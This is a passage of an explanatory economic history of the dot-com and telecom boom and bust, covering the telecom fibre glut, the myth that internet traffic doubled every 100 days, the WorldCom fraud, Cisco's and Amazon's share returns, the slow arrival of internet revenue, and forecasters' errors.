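By then the United States had been through a recession, which the National Bureau of Economic Research dates from March to November 2001. Businesses cut their spending on equipment, but households kept buying, and total output barely fell. Unemployment rose for much longer, from 4.3% at the start of the recession to 6.3% in June 2003. The collapse in technology shares and investment was a major cause of the recession, though the Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates in 1999 and 2000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did further damage.

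Share prices took far longer to recover than the economy did:

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Adjusted to the consumer prices of March 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 1995, Netscape's listing | about 1,000 | about 1,120 |
| 5 December 1996, Greenspan's speech | about 1,300 | about 1,400 |
| 10 March 2000, the peak | 5,049 | 5,049 |
| 9 October 2002, the low | 1,114 | about 1,050 |
| 23 April 2015 | 5,056 | about 3,660 |
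| January 2018 | about 7,400 | about 5,110 |

The index regained its peak after fifteen years, or nearly eighteen after adjusting for inflation. In February 2009, during a later financial crisis, the inflation-adjusted index was 21% below its level at the time of Greenspan's speech, according to R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*. Investors who bought at the peak and required a return of 10% a year had lost about three-quarters of their money in present-value terms by the time the index recovered, ignoring small dividends. Many who had picked individual shares did worse, because the index replaces companies that fail and their shareholders get nothing from its recovery.

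### How many internet companies survived

Fewer internet companies failed than the fall in share prices might suggest. Goldfarb and colleagues studied 1,142 funding requests that entrepreneurs had sent to a single venture capital fund between 1998 and 2002. Most of those entrepreneurs never obtained venture capital, so the sample includes many small companies that newspapers ignored. Of the 788 internet businesses that had built a website and had something to sell, 48% were still offering their service in 2004, either independently or under a new owner.

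That survival rate depends somewhat on the definition. It includes 57 acquired companies as survivors, some of which may have been sold in distress. Without them the survival rate is 41%. Another 205 internet businesses never launched, and if they count as failures, it is 38%. Even on these definitions, many of the companies survived. Between 2000 and 2003, 6% to 15% of the internet companies closed each year, rising to 19% in 2004. Among early American car makers, the closure rate was 15% a year from 1900 to 1909 and 21% in the shakeout of 1910 and 1911. The tyre industry lost 30% of its makers in 1921. Ordinary new manufacturers do better than any of these groups, with about two-thirds lasting five years.

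Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the boom produced too few internet companies. If entrepreneurs believed that only the first and largest could win, many with modest ideas would have stayed out, leaving less competition for those who went ahead. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, compares two online grocers. Webvan tried to be the first to dominate home delivery and went bankrupt in 2001. FreshDirect started later, worked from a single site in New York, and put off expansion while it improved its methods.

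The survival figures fit this argument but do not prove it, because a small website costs so little to run that its owner may keep it open for years with hardly any profit, however many rivals it has. Companies that had raised money from venture capital funds or other private investors were no more likely to survive than the rest. This counts against Get Big Fast, since the money was supposed to secure their markets.

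Whether a company survived is also a poor guide to what its investors earned. A business that raised money at 40 times its sales could survive as a sound small company and still lose its shareholders nearly everything. Investors could also make money overall even when many of their companies failed. In a study cited by Goldfarb and colleagues, Hendershott examined more than 435 internet companies and found that each dollar of venture capital put into them between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of that gain came from a handful of companies that the funds had backed between 1995 and 1997, before prices rose sharply.

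## The telecommunications build and its collapse, 1996 to 2003

Most internet companies owned little more than computers and office furniture, but the companies that carried their data needed trenches, undersea cables and switching stations, and they paid for much of this with borrowed money. Their networks used fibre-optic cable, which contains strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. The strands are cheap compared with digging a trench, so companies usually lay far more of them than they need at first.

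### The 1996 Act and the new networks

President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996. In most American cities, one company still ran nearly all the local telephone lines. The Act required these companies to connect their rivals' calls and rent them lines. In return, the regional companies that had once belonged to AT&T could sell long-distance service once they opened their local markets. Long-distance service had been competitive since the 1980s, but the new local carriers needed their traffic carried between cities, and investors were eager to finance that service.

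More than a dozen companies built expensive networks, Dreazen reported in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Wall Street Journal, 2002). Qwest laid cable beside railway tracks, and Williams threaded it through disused gas pipelines. A consultant told Gerena, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company in Washington, D.C., was laying fibre beside what another had laid a month earlier. The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching.

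The investment figures below come from the official series *Private fixed investment in equipment and software* on FRED, and the revenue figures come from Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*.

| Year | US business investment in communications equipment | US telecommunications revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $70.8 billion | $212 billion |
| 1997 | $80.0 billion | $231 billion |
| 1998 | $87.1 billion | $246 billion |
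| 1999 | $98.7 billion | $269 billion |
| 2000 | $123.3 billion | $293 billion |
| 2001 | $109.1 billion | $302 billion |
| 2002 | $83.7 billion | $294 billion |
| 2003 | $82.2 billion | about $300 billion |

Telecommunications investment rose by 74% between 1996 and 2000, while revenue rose by 38%. Some accounts give a steeper rise in investment, from about $62 billion to $135 billion. The official series includes equipment that ordinary businesses bought for their offices and leaves out the cost of digging, so it is only a rough measure of what the carriers spent.

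The telecommunications industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to Noam (2006). A carrier that had borrowed to build a network owed interest whether or not any traffic arrived, so it could not respond to disappointing sales just by shrinking, as an internet company with no debt could.

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom makes sense only in the context of changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. Their argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the most influential forecast of the period relied on a number that anyone could have checked.

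### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce stated that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". At that rate traffic grows more than twelvefold in a year. The department took the figure from a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which got it from Mike O'Dell, chief scientist at UUNet. UUNet ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links between cities, and belonged to the telephone company WorldCom. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in reports from the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator.

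The claim had briefly been almost true. Coffman and Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, compiled traffic estimates in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). In December 1994 the main American backbone carried about 16 terabytes, or 16 trillion bytes. Two years later American backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month, a 92-fold increase, or one doubling every 112 days. Web browsers and flat monthly prices had brought in the general public. In 1997 growth slowed to roughly one doubling a year, its pace in the early 1990s, and stayed there.

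The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996:

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | At one doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 38 million |

After four years, the claimed figure is more than a thousand times the real one. The estimates are rough, because most carriers kept their traffic secret, and Coffman and Odlyzko count any growth from 70% to 150% a year as "doubling", but no plausible error could explain such a large gap.

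Simple arithmetic could have shown that the claim was false, even without traffic data. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* applies the common version, a doubling every three months, to the six years from the end of 1994. At that rate, traffic would have grown by a factor of almost 17 million, and each of 500 million users would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

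UUNet seems to have counted its network's capacity as traffic. WorldCom officials later told Dreazen that the number had always referred to capacity. It was an odd measure even of capacity, because in May 2000 O'Dell used a unit that multiplied the speed of each link by its length, so a longer network counted as bigger even if it carried no more data. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, that by the end of that year O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled annually while capacity grew eightfold.

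Other companies kept using the claim. In September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. Around the same time James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

When Odlyzko asked members of the mailing list, engineers who had worked at large networks said they had been sure by the late 1990s that the story was false. They kept quiet partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the story helped them get money for expansion. Managers at one carrier, Genuity, feared that investors would take reports of slower growth as a sign that the company was losing customers to rivals. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Its own traffic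 was growing fourfold, so its managers thought they were losing market share when their share was in fact doubling. Odlyzko corrected them at a meeting in late 2000, and many seemed disappointed.

A second belief, that any new capacity would be used, made the first seem less important. Jack Grubman, an influential telecommunications analyst, wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". The British academic network JANET provided a test in May 1998, when it doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. A press release reported brisk use of the new capacity, but Coffman and Odlyzko checked daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On weekdays, the busier direction of the link went from nearly 60% full to about 35% full.

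### Five hundred times the capacity

While companies were burying more cable, engineers found ways to send far more data through each strand of fibre. Older equipment sent one colour of laser light down a strand. Newer equipment combined dozens of colours, each carrying its own stream of data, and separated them at the other end. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold and the potential capacity of each strand grew a hundredfold. Together, these increases multiplied potential capacity by about 500, while demand grew about fourfold.

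Demand grew so much more slowly than internet traffic because the internet was still a small part of it. Odlyzko gives each service's share of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997 and its yearly growth. Compounding those rates for four years gives his total:

| Service | Share at the end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size after four years (all services in 1997 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
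| Lines and data networks for businesses | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Public internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand quadrupled while the amount of fibre grew fivefold, which would have been enough even without better equipment. Better equipment on the old fibre would also have met the demand by itself, many times over. Some new cable was still useful because carriers need spare routes and the old cables did not go everywhere.

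If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown 25,000-fold. Since it started as a tenth of total demand on the network, total demand would have risen about 2,500 times, and the country would have had only a fifth of the capacity it needed. Builders who believed the claim therefore had a good reason to keep adding capacity.

Growth in internet traffic added little revenue. Americans paid under $25 billion for internet connections in 2000, while the whole telephone industry took in around $300 billion, according to Coffman and Odlyzko. In *Crisis and Mythology*, Odlyzko calculates that a carrier earned about $3.50 per megabyte of mobile phone calls and 2.5 cents per megabyte of home broadband.

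### Unused fibre and falling prices

By 2002 carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States, according to an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography, quoted by Dreazen. The figure exaggerates the waste, since carriers had always meant to leave many of the cheap strands unused, or "dark". *Too Much Fiber?*, in Optics & Photonics News, reported that many analysts saw no glut because they expected traffic to double every year for the rest of the decade.

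If each strand's capacity had stayed the same, traffic that doubled every year would have filled the fibre in a little over five years. But carriers could add capacity by putting better equipment on strands they were already using. By Odlyzko's figures, one strand with the best equipment of the time could carry 800 billion bits a second, about two to three times the average flow on all American internet backbones at the end of 2002.

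The surplus therefore has no clear end date. Laser Focus World found the surplus hard to measure even at the time, because some connections were still congested and calls from its Boston office to London sometimes failed. Some of the dark fibre probably never carried any traffic, because carriers later pulled better cable through spare ducts in the same trenches. American businesses' spending on communications equipment did not return to its 2000 level until 2015, even before adjusting for inflation.

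Prices fell much faster than the surplus shrank. Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices dropped by an average of 65% in each of the two years before his article, or 88% in total. A carrier that doubled its traffic every year, as the internet did, and sold all of it at the new prices would still have lost 30% of its revenue each year.

The Canadian company 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million. The cable's working equipment could carry nearly three times the average internet traffic across the Atlantic, and the cable cost $10 million a year to run. If 360networks had borrowed the full construction cost at 10%, it would have needed $95 million a year to cover interest and running costs. The new owner, borrowing the purchase price at the same rate, would have needed less than $12 million. It could therefore make money at prices that would ruin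 a competitor still paying for its own cable. Carriers that shed their debts in bankruptcy court had the same advantage, and Dreazen warned that these carriers might drive others into bankruptcy.

### Loans from equipment makers

Companies that sold equipment for the new networks also lent carriers some of the money to buy it. Suppose a manufacturer lends a new carrier $100 million, and the carrier spends it on the manufacturer's switches, which cost $80 million to make. The manufacturer reports $100 million of sales and $20 million of profit, although the only cash it has received is the money it lent. If the carrier then fails and the manufacturer recovers only $20 million of the loan, it must report a loss of $80 million, four times the profit it reported on the sale.

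Lucent, the former manufacturing arm of AT&T, relied on lending to customers more than its rivals did. By September 2000 it had committed up to $8.1 billion in customer loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. Its Canadian rival Nortel had committed about $3.1 billion, and Cisco about $2.4 billion. Many of the borrowers were young carriers that banks considered too risky.

Winstar, which linked office buildings to the telephone network with rooftop antennas, was one of Lucent's largest borrowers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report the sales sooner. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. Another company bought Winstar's business that December for $42.5 million.

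Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for customers' bad debts in its 2001 and 2002 financial years, and Nortel set aside hundreds of millions of dollars in 2001. Both companies lost far more when new orders disappeared. By 2003 Lucent's annual revenue was less than a third of its 2000 level. The manufacturers' loans to customers had made demand look stronger, and when the lending stopped, the manufacturers lost the loans and the customers at the same time.

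### Global Crossing and WorldCom

Global Crossing, founded in 1997, laid the first transatlantic cable not owned by a group of established telephone companies. In its business plan, the company assumed that demand would double every year, and it did. The company also assumed that competitors would struggle to obtain undersea cable, ships and permits, but they obtained them, and many expected traffic to grow much faster than Global Crossing had forecast.

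As prices fell, Global Crossing began swapping capacity with other carriers. Each sold the other a similar amount, and Global Crossing counted its half in the sales figures it gave investors. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, and the old shareholders got nothing.

In his slides, Odlyzko blames the crash mainly on absurd traffic forecasts. Global Crossing's failure suggests that even a company that forecast the market's growth correctly could go bankrupt if a dozen others built for the same customers.

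WorldCom, the second-largest long-distance carrier in the United States, paid telephone companies to complete its customers' calls, as other carriers did. It also rented capacity, some of it for internet traffic that never came. These payments were ordinary running costs, but WorldCom recorded part of them as capital expenditure, so they reduced its profits only gradually, as depreciation. If a company spreads $3.8 billion of running costs over ten years in this way, its profit in the first year is $3.42 billion too high.

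WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of such entries in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy in July, the largest American company to have done so by then. The known total of false accounting had passed $7.4 billion by the time Dreazen wrote, and investigators eventually put it at about $11 billion. The scandal destroyed what confidence investors still had in the industry, but by then prices had been collapsing for two years and many carriers had already failed. Like George Hudson's frauds in the 1840s, WorldCom's false accounts hid a shortage of revenue but were not the main cause of it.

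Customers hardly cut their spending. American telecommunications revenue rose by 3% in 2001 and fell by 2.7% in 2002. But the carriers' capital spending dropped by half, according to Noam, so equipment manufacturers suffered most.

### Cisco after the peak

Cisco Systems makes routers, the machines that direct data between networks. Unlike most of the new carriers, it was very profitable and had almost no debt. Its shares closed at $80.06 on 27 March 2000. Tiarsmith (2026) uses that price in *In March 2000, Cisco Briefly Became The World's Most Valuable Company* to show how much shareholders can lose on an excellent business. Fortune (2026) puts Cisco's market value that month at more than $500 billion. In the financial year that ended in July 2000, Cisco had revenue of $18.9 billion and a profit of $2.7 billion, so investors were paying at least 26 times its revenue and 187 times its profit.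 In late 1999, the shares had traded at 96.7 times forecast earnings, which already allowed for rapid growth, according to Parameter (2025).

Late in 2000, Cisco's orders were still about 70% higher than a year earlier, but within months they were about 30% lower. Revenue fell from $6.7 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of parts it had bought for sales that never came, and it cut about 8,500 jobs. Nearly new Cisco equipment from bankrupt customers also went on sale at a fraction of its original price. By October 2002, the company's market value was around $60 billion.

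The company's annual revenue recovered long before its share price did. Revenue passed its 2001 level in 2005 and reached $56.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, three times the figure for 2000. That is growth of 4.5% a year over 25 years, which is respectable for a large company but far too slow to justify the price investors had paid.

On 10 December 2025 Cisco's shares reached $80.25, passing the peak they had set more than 25 years and eight months earlier. Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025), in *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, attribute the new record largely to spending on AI. By then earnings per share were eight times their 1999 level, although total profit had only quadrupled, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. Cisco had spent much of its profit buying back its own shares,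 so the earnings were divided among fewer shares. Because there were fewer shares, the company was worth only a little over $300 billion when the share price regained its old high.

At a discount rate of 10%, $80.25 received in December 2025 was worth about $7 in March 2000. Investors who bought at the peak had therefore lost about 91% of their money in present-value terms, or slightly less if we count the dividends that Cisco began paying in 2011. The shares climbed to $119.36 in May 2026 but had fallen to $96.54 by 13 November (Moadel, *Cisco Slides 5% Despite Raising AI Outlook to $9 Billion*, 2026). They would have had to trade above $150 to match the rise in consumer prices since the peak. In the same week of November, Cisco announced quarterly revenue of $18.52 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Cisco Q1 2027*, 2026), almost as much as its revenue for the whole of its 2000 financial year.

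## How long internet revenue took to arrive, 1995 to 2025

Cisco's shares took more than 25 years to return to $80, but the markets that had excited its shareholders in the 1990s kept growing. Americans now spend over $1 trillion a year in online shops, and advertisers pay nearly $300 billion a year to reach them on the internet. A third large market, cloud computing, did not exist during the boom. Cloud companies rent out computers and storage over the internet, and the largest is Amazon Web Services (AWS), a division of the online retailer Amazon.

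| Year | US online advertising | US online retail, without travel | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $0.9 billion | – | – |
| 2000 | $8.1 billion | about $28 billion | – |
| 2002 | $6.0 billion | about $45 billion | – |
| 2005 | $12.5 billion | about $90 billion | – |
| 2010 | $26.0 billion | about $170 billion | not published |
| 2015 | $59.6 billion | about $340 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 2020 | $139.8 billion | about $800 billion | $45.4 billion |
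| 2025 | $294.6 billion | $1,231 billion | $128.7 billion |

The advertising figures come from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association whose accountants survey the companies that sell the ads. IAB (2005) covers the first ten years, and IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) extends the figures to 2025. The Census Bureau estimates retail sales every quarter, and Amazon publishes AWS's sales.

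### Advertising

Online advertising sales more than doubled every year from 1996 to 1999. In the first quarter of 2000 they were 177% higher than a year earlier, but by the first quarter of 2001 they were shrinking. They fell from $2.12 billion in the last quarter of 2000 to $1.45 billion in the third quarter of 2002, and annual sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2004.

Many of the advertisers had been internet companies spending their investors' money, and they stopped buying when the money ran out. Some of the revenue had never involved cash, because websites swapped advertising space and each booked a sale. In 1999 Forrester's *Online Advertising To Reach $33 Billion Worldwide By 2004* made deductions for such swaps and for advertising that internet companies bought from one another. Forrester put American spending that year at $2.8 billion, against the IAB's $4.6 billion, though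 part of the gap may be because Forrester's estimate was too low. After the internet provider AOL restated its accounts, the IAB cut its totals by $77 million for 2001 and $138 million for 2002, according to InternetNews' *IAB: Online Ad Rebound Underway*.

The recovery came largely from paid search, in which an advertiser pays a search engine each time someone clicks on a link beside the results. Paid search hardly existed in 2000 but brought in $3.9 billion in 2004. All other online advertising, the kind investors had paid for in the boom, came to less than $6 billion in 2004, well below the $8.1 billion of 2000.

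Even with the two bad years, internet advertising grew fast by the standards of earlier media. In current dollars, it brought in $9.6 billion in its tenth year, according to IAB, compared with $8.9 billion for broadcast television and $3.2 billion for cable in their tenth years.

### Retail and cloud computing

Census Bureau records of online retail begin in the last quarter of 1999, when online shops took 0.6% of American retail sales. Their share was about 2% five years later, about 4% after ten years and about 11% by the end of 2019. It rose to roughly 16% during the pandemic in the spring of 2020, then fell back, and was still only 16.0% in early 2025. It reached 17.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). More than four-fifths of retail spending therefore still takes place offline, 27 years after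 investors priced shares as if online shops would put toy shops and supermarkets out of business.

The best figures for the years before 1999 are Forrester's, which include travel. Online sales rose from $700 million in 1996 to more than $8 billion in 1998, according to *Business 2.0* magazine, and to $114 billion in 2003, according to McClain's *Online Retailing*. Sales excluding travel passed $100 billion around 2005.

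AWS opened in 2006, but Amazon did not publish its sales until April 2015, when it called AWS "a $5 billion business" (Amazon (2015)). The accounts released then went back to 2013, when AWS had sales of $3.1 billion. Sales doubled every year and a half over the next three years. If they had grown at the same pace before 2013, they would have reached $1 billion in around 2011. In April 2016 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders that AWS was reaching $10 billion in annual sales faster than Amazon itself had (AWSInsider's *Amazon CEO* (2016)).

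The next table uses the full year closest to each mark:

| | $1 billion to $10 billion | Doubling time | $10 billion to $100 billion | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US online advertising | 7 years (1997–2004) | 2.1 years | 14 years (2004–2018) | 4.0 years |
| US online retail, with travel | 2 years (1996–1998) | 0.6 years | 5 years (1998–2003) | 1.3 years |
| AWS | about 5 years (2011–2016) | about 1.5 years | 8 years (2016–2024) | 2.5 years |
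| Amazon, all sales | 7 years (1999–2006) | 2.6 years | 9 years (2006–2015) | 2.7 years |

Online retail revenue appears to have grown by far the fastest, but shops pay most of it to the makers of the goods. At the ordinary retailer's margin of 1.9%, $100 billion of sales produces $1.9 billion of profit. A search engine might earn the same profit on less than $10 billion of sales.

Once sales passed $10 billion, they took about twice as long to double in the two American markets and about two-thirds longer at AWS. If online advertising had kept its earlier pace, it would have reached $100 billion in 2011 instead of 2018. Amazon as a whole hardly slowed because it kept adding businesses, first music and toys, then other merchants' goods, then cloud computing. AWS has recently sped up again, growing by 37% in the second quarter of 2026 (Amazon (2026)) as companies bought computing power for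 AI.

### What forecasters expected

Researchers during the boom disagreed even about the recent past. According to IAB, the research firm eMarketer found nearly two dozen organisations with estimates of online advertising in 2001, ranging from $2.5 billion to $19.0 billion. Some of the disagreement among the forecasts below is therefore about what to count. The forecasters, including Forrester, Gartner and Giga, sold their research to companies planning to do business online.

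| Market and year | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US advertising, 2002 | Simba, 1998–99 | $7.1 billion | $6.0 billion | Roughly right |
| US advertising, 2003 | Forrester, August 1998 | $10.5 billion | $7.3 billion | Two years late |
| US advertising, 2002 | eMarketer, April 1999 | $8.9 billion | $6.0 billion | Two years late |
| US advertising, 2004 | Forrester, 1999 | $22 billion | $9.6 billion | Four years late |
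| US advertising, 2005 | Myers Group, 1999 | $32 billion | $12.5 billion | Six years late |
| US retail with travel, 2003 | Forrester, 1998 | $108 billion | $114 billion | Roughly right |
| US retail with travel, 2004 | Forrester, 1999 | $184 billion | $141 billion | About two years late |
| US consumer sales, 2004 | Giga, July 2000 | $233 billion | $141 billion | About three years late |
| US retail with travel, 2005 | Forrester, 2000 | $269 billion | about $172 billion | About three years late |
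| US trade between businesses, 2004 | Forrester, 2000 | $2.7 trillion | no comparable count | Wrong about who would handle it |
| World trade between businesses, 2004 | Gartner, February 2000 | $7.3 trillion | about $2.4 trillion, by a 2002 projection | Wrong |

For retail, the 2005 outcome is Forrester's forecast from early that year, and the delays are calculated as if sales kept growing at the 22% rate it forecast then.

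Forrester's forecasts became less accurate as the boom went on. The firm made three retail forecasts, each about five years ahead. The first (InternetNews, *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*) was 5% too low, the second (Forrester, *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*) was 30% too high, and the third was 56% too high. The error in its advertising forecasts rose from 44% for one forecast (ClickZ, *Global Online Ad Spending to Hit $15 Billion by 2003*) to 129% for another made within about a year.

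One likely reason is that early forecasts had been too cautious. A Forrester analyst told Business 2.0 that nobody had believed in online shopping before the strong Christmas sales of 1998. Forecasters then raised their figures and had little reason to lower them while sales kept beating estimates. In 2000, with online shops closing every month, Forrester raised its estimate of that year's sales by 16%.

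Simba's forecast for 2002 came close partly by luck. InternetNews' *Online Ad Expenditures to Reach $7.1 Billion by 2002* describes its forecast of rapid growth that would peak in 1999 and then slow. Online advertising instead passed $7.1 billion in 2000 and then fell back below it. The Myers Group made the boldest forecast. It expected the industry to slow a little in 2001 and then enjoy "extraordinary growth in 2002 and beyond" (InternetNews' *Online Ad Spending to Hit $32 Billion in 2005*), but sales in 2002 were the lowest in three years.

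Forecasts of online trade between businesses did worse. Gartner expected it to grow fiftyfold in five years, from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, according to Datamation's *GartnerGroup projects worldwide B2B e-commerce market to soar to $7.29 trillion* (2000). During the downturn, Gartner cut its 2004 forecast only to $6.0 trillion and predicted $1.9 trillion for 2002 (Pinsent Masons). eMarketer's estimate for 2002 was less than half that, and Onrec's *E-commerce worth trillions* adds that online orders made up slightly under 2% of American business trade in 2001. Official American statistics can't show how far off the forecasts were, because they include orders sent over private data links that large companies had used since before the web.

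Forrester also wrongly expected independent online marketplaces to handle 53% of the $2.7 trillion (ClickZ's *B2B Gets Whole New Look*). More than 2,200 such marketplaces existed in early 2001, but most closed within a few years because large companies preferred to deal directly with suppliers they knew. Even if the forecast had come true, the marketplaces would have earned only a fraction of the value of the trade they handled. A 1% fee on $1.4 trillion of orders would have brought in $14 billion, split among 2,200 marketplaces.

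Share prices implied higher sales than the forecasts did. On the assumptions most favorable to investors, the internet companies in Ofek and Richardson's sample needed $610 billion of sales in 2010 to justify their prices. American online retail and advertising came to about $196 billion that year. With AWS included, the total passed $610 billion in about 2018, and at a discount rate of 10%, an eight-year delay removes 53% of the value. The comparison is rough because it omits revenue from foreign online shops, software and internet access, which some of the companies had. It also includes Google and the websites of old retail chains, whose sales did not benefit the shareholders of 2000.

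### Amazon

Amazon began selling books in 1995 and listed its shares in May 1997. Its yearly sales, in billions of dollars, were:

| Year | Sales | Year | Sales | Year | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 0.02 | 2006 | 10.7 | 2016 | 136.0 |
| 1997 | 0.15 | 2007 | 14.8 | 2017 | 177.9 |
| 1998 | 0.61 | 2008 | 19.2 | 2018 | 232.9 |
| 1999 | 1.6 | 2009 | 24.5 | 2019 | 280.5 |
| 2000 | 2.8 | 2010 | 34.2 | 2020 | 386.1 |
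| 2001 | 3.1 | 2011 | 48.1 | 2021 | 469.8 |
| 2002 | 3.9 | 2012 | 61.1 | 2022 | 514.0 |
| 2003 | 5.3 | 2013 | 74.5 | 2023 | 574.8 |
| 2004 | 6.9 | 2014 | 89.0 | 2024 | 638.0 |
| 2005 | 8.5 | 2015 | 107.0 | 2025 | 716.9 |

Amazon's sales rose every year, including 2001, but its shares fell by 94%, from a peak close of $106.69 on 10 December 1999 to $5.97 on 28 September 2001. The company lost $1.4 billion in 2000. It could keep operating partly because it had borrowed €690 million from European investors that February, a month before the Nasdaq's peak. It made its first full-year profit in 2003.

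At the peak Amazon had a market value of about $37 billion, 22 times its 1999 sales. To justify that value, it needed $24 billion of sales in 2009, assuming a discount rate of 10%, a profit margin of 20% and a final price-to-earnings ratio of 20. It sold $24.5 billion. Hardly any company in Chan and colleagues' data had grown so fast for so long, yet someone who bought at the peak did not break even until October 2009. Amazon's profit margin was less than 4%, not the assumed 20%. At its actual margin it needed about $130 billion of sales, which it did not reach until 2016.

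The next table follows $10,000 invested at the peak. Amazon has never paid a dividend, so the share price gives the whole return.

| Date | Value of the shares | Value at 10% a year | Value at 16% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2001 | $560 | $11,900 | $13,100 |
| 23 October 2009 | $11,100 | $25,600 | $43,300 |
| End of 2015 | $63,400 | $46,200 | $108,000 |
| End of 2025 | $433,000 | $120,000 | $478,000 |

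Amazon's shares regained their peak in 2009, almost six years before the Nasdaq did, but investors who bought at that peak had not earned 10% a year until 2015. Amazon first published the sales of AWS, its cloud-computing business, that same year. In the last quarter of 2015, AWS brought in 7% of Amazon's sales and about 40% of its operating income, according to Quartz's *Amazon Web Services is now an $8 billion-a-year cloud-computing machine*. Much of the eventual return to investors who bought in 1999, when Amazon was an online shop, came from a business it opened more than six years later.

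Amazon shares bought at the boom's peak price earned 15.6% a year over 26 years. That is an excellent return for any share, but it is slightly below the 16% that Ofek and Richardson thought reasonable for such risky companies, so even the boom's greatest success was only about fairly priced at its peak. To earn that return, an investor also had to pick Amazon. Someone who split the money equally between Amazon and three companies that failed would have earned 9.6% a year. Amazon's own managers also picked badly in 1999, when they bought about half of Pets.com, which later failed.

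### Who collected the revenue

IAB put American online advertising revenue in 2025 at $114.2 billion for search and $117.7 billion for social media. Together they made up almost four-fifths of the market, but neither was a significant business in 2000. Google sold its first search advertising in 2000 and did not list its shares until August 2004. Facebook, now Meta, started in February 2004 and listed in 2012.

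An investor who correctly foresaw the growth of online advertising in January 2000 would probably have bought Yahoo, the most visited website. Yahoo had a market value of about $125 billion, more than 200 times its 1999 sales. To justify that price under the assumptions used for Amazon, it needed about $82 billion of sales in 2010, three times the size of the entire American online advertising market that year. Its sales grew twelvefold by 2008, to $7.2 billion, but Google had taken most of the search market. The telephone company Verizon bought Yahoo's internet business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion. By then, most of what Yahoo's shareholders had left was a stake in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba.

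Cloud computing was even harder to invest in early. The closest listed companies in 2000 were ones like Exodus, which housed other companies' web servers in its data centres and filed for bankruptcy in September 2001. In retail, some of the online revenue went to companies that the internet was supposed to replace. Forrester surveyed 137 retailers about their online business in 2004 and found the highest operating margins, 32%, at catalogue companies, which already had warehouses and experience of posting parcels. The survey covered only retailers willing to share their accounts, so its margins are probably higher than those of the industry as a whole.

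Online advertising was no less concentrated after the crash. The ten largest sellers took 71% of revenue in late 2004 and 84% in 2025. Investors could have bought shares in the largest, Google, without guessing in advance which company would win, because it was already profitable and led its market when it listed. At the end of its first day of trading, Google was worth about $27 billion, or 19 times its 2003 sales, compared with 43 times sales for the median technology company that listed in 1999.

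## Why internet prices ran ahead of revenue: the economists' explanations

Economists still disagree about whether the investors who paid 43 times sales for new technology companies in 1999 made a mistake. Some argue that these investors were making reasonable bets on a very uncertain future. Others argue that optimists set the prices because sceptics had no good way to bet against the shares.

### Uncertain growth

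The rational explanation starts by valuing a mature company at next year's payout divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 6%, the shares are worth 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25 times next year's payout.

If growth is instead equally likely to be 3% or 9%, the average is still 6%, but the shares are worth 14 times the payout in the bad case and 100 times in the good one, for an average of 57. Value rises ever faster as growth approaches the discount rate, so the good case raises the average value far more than the bad case lowers it.

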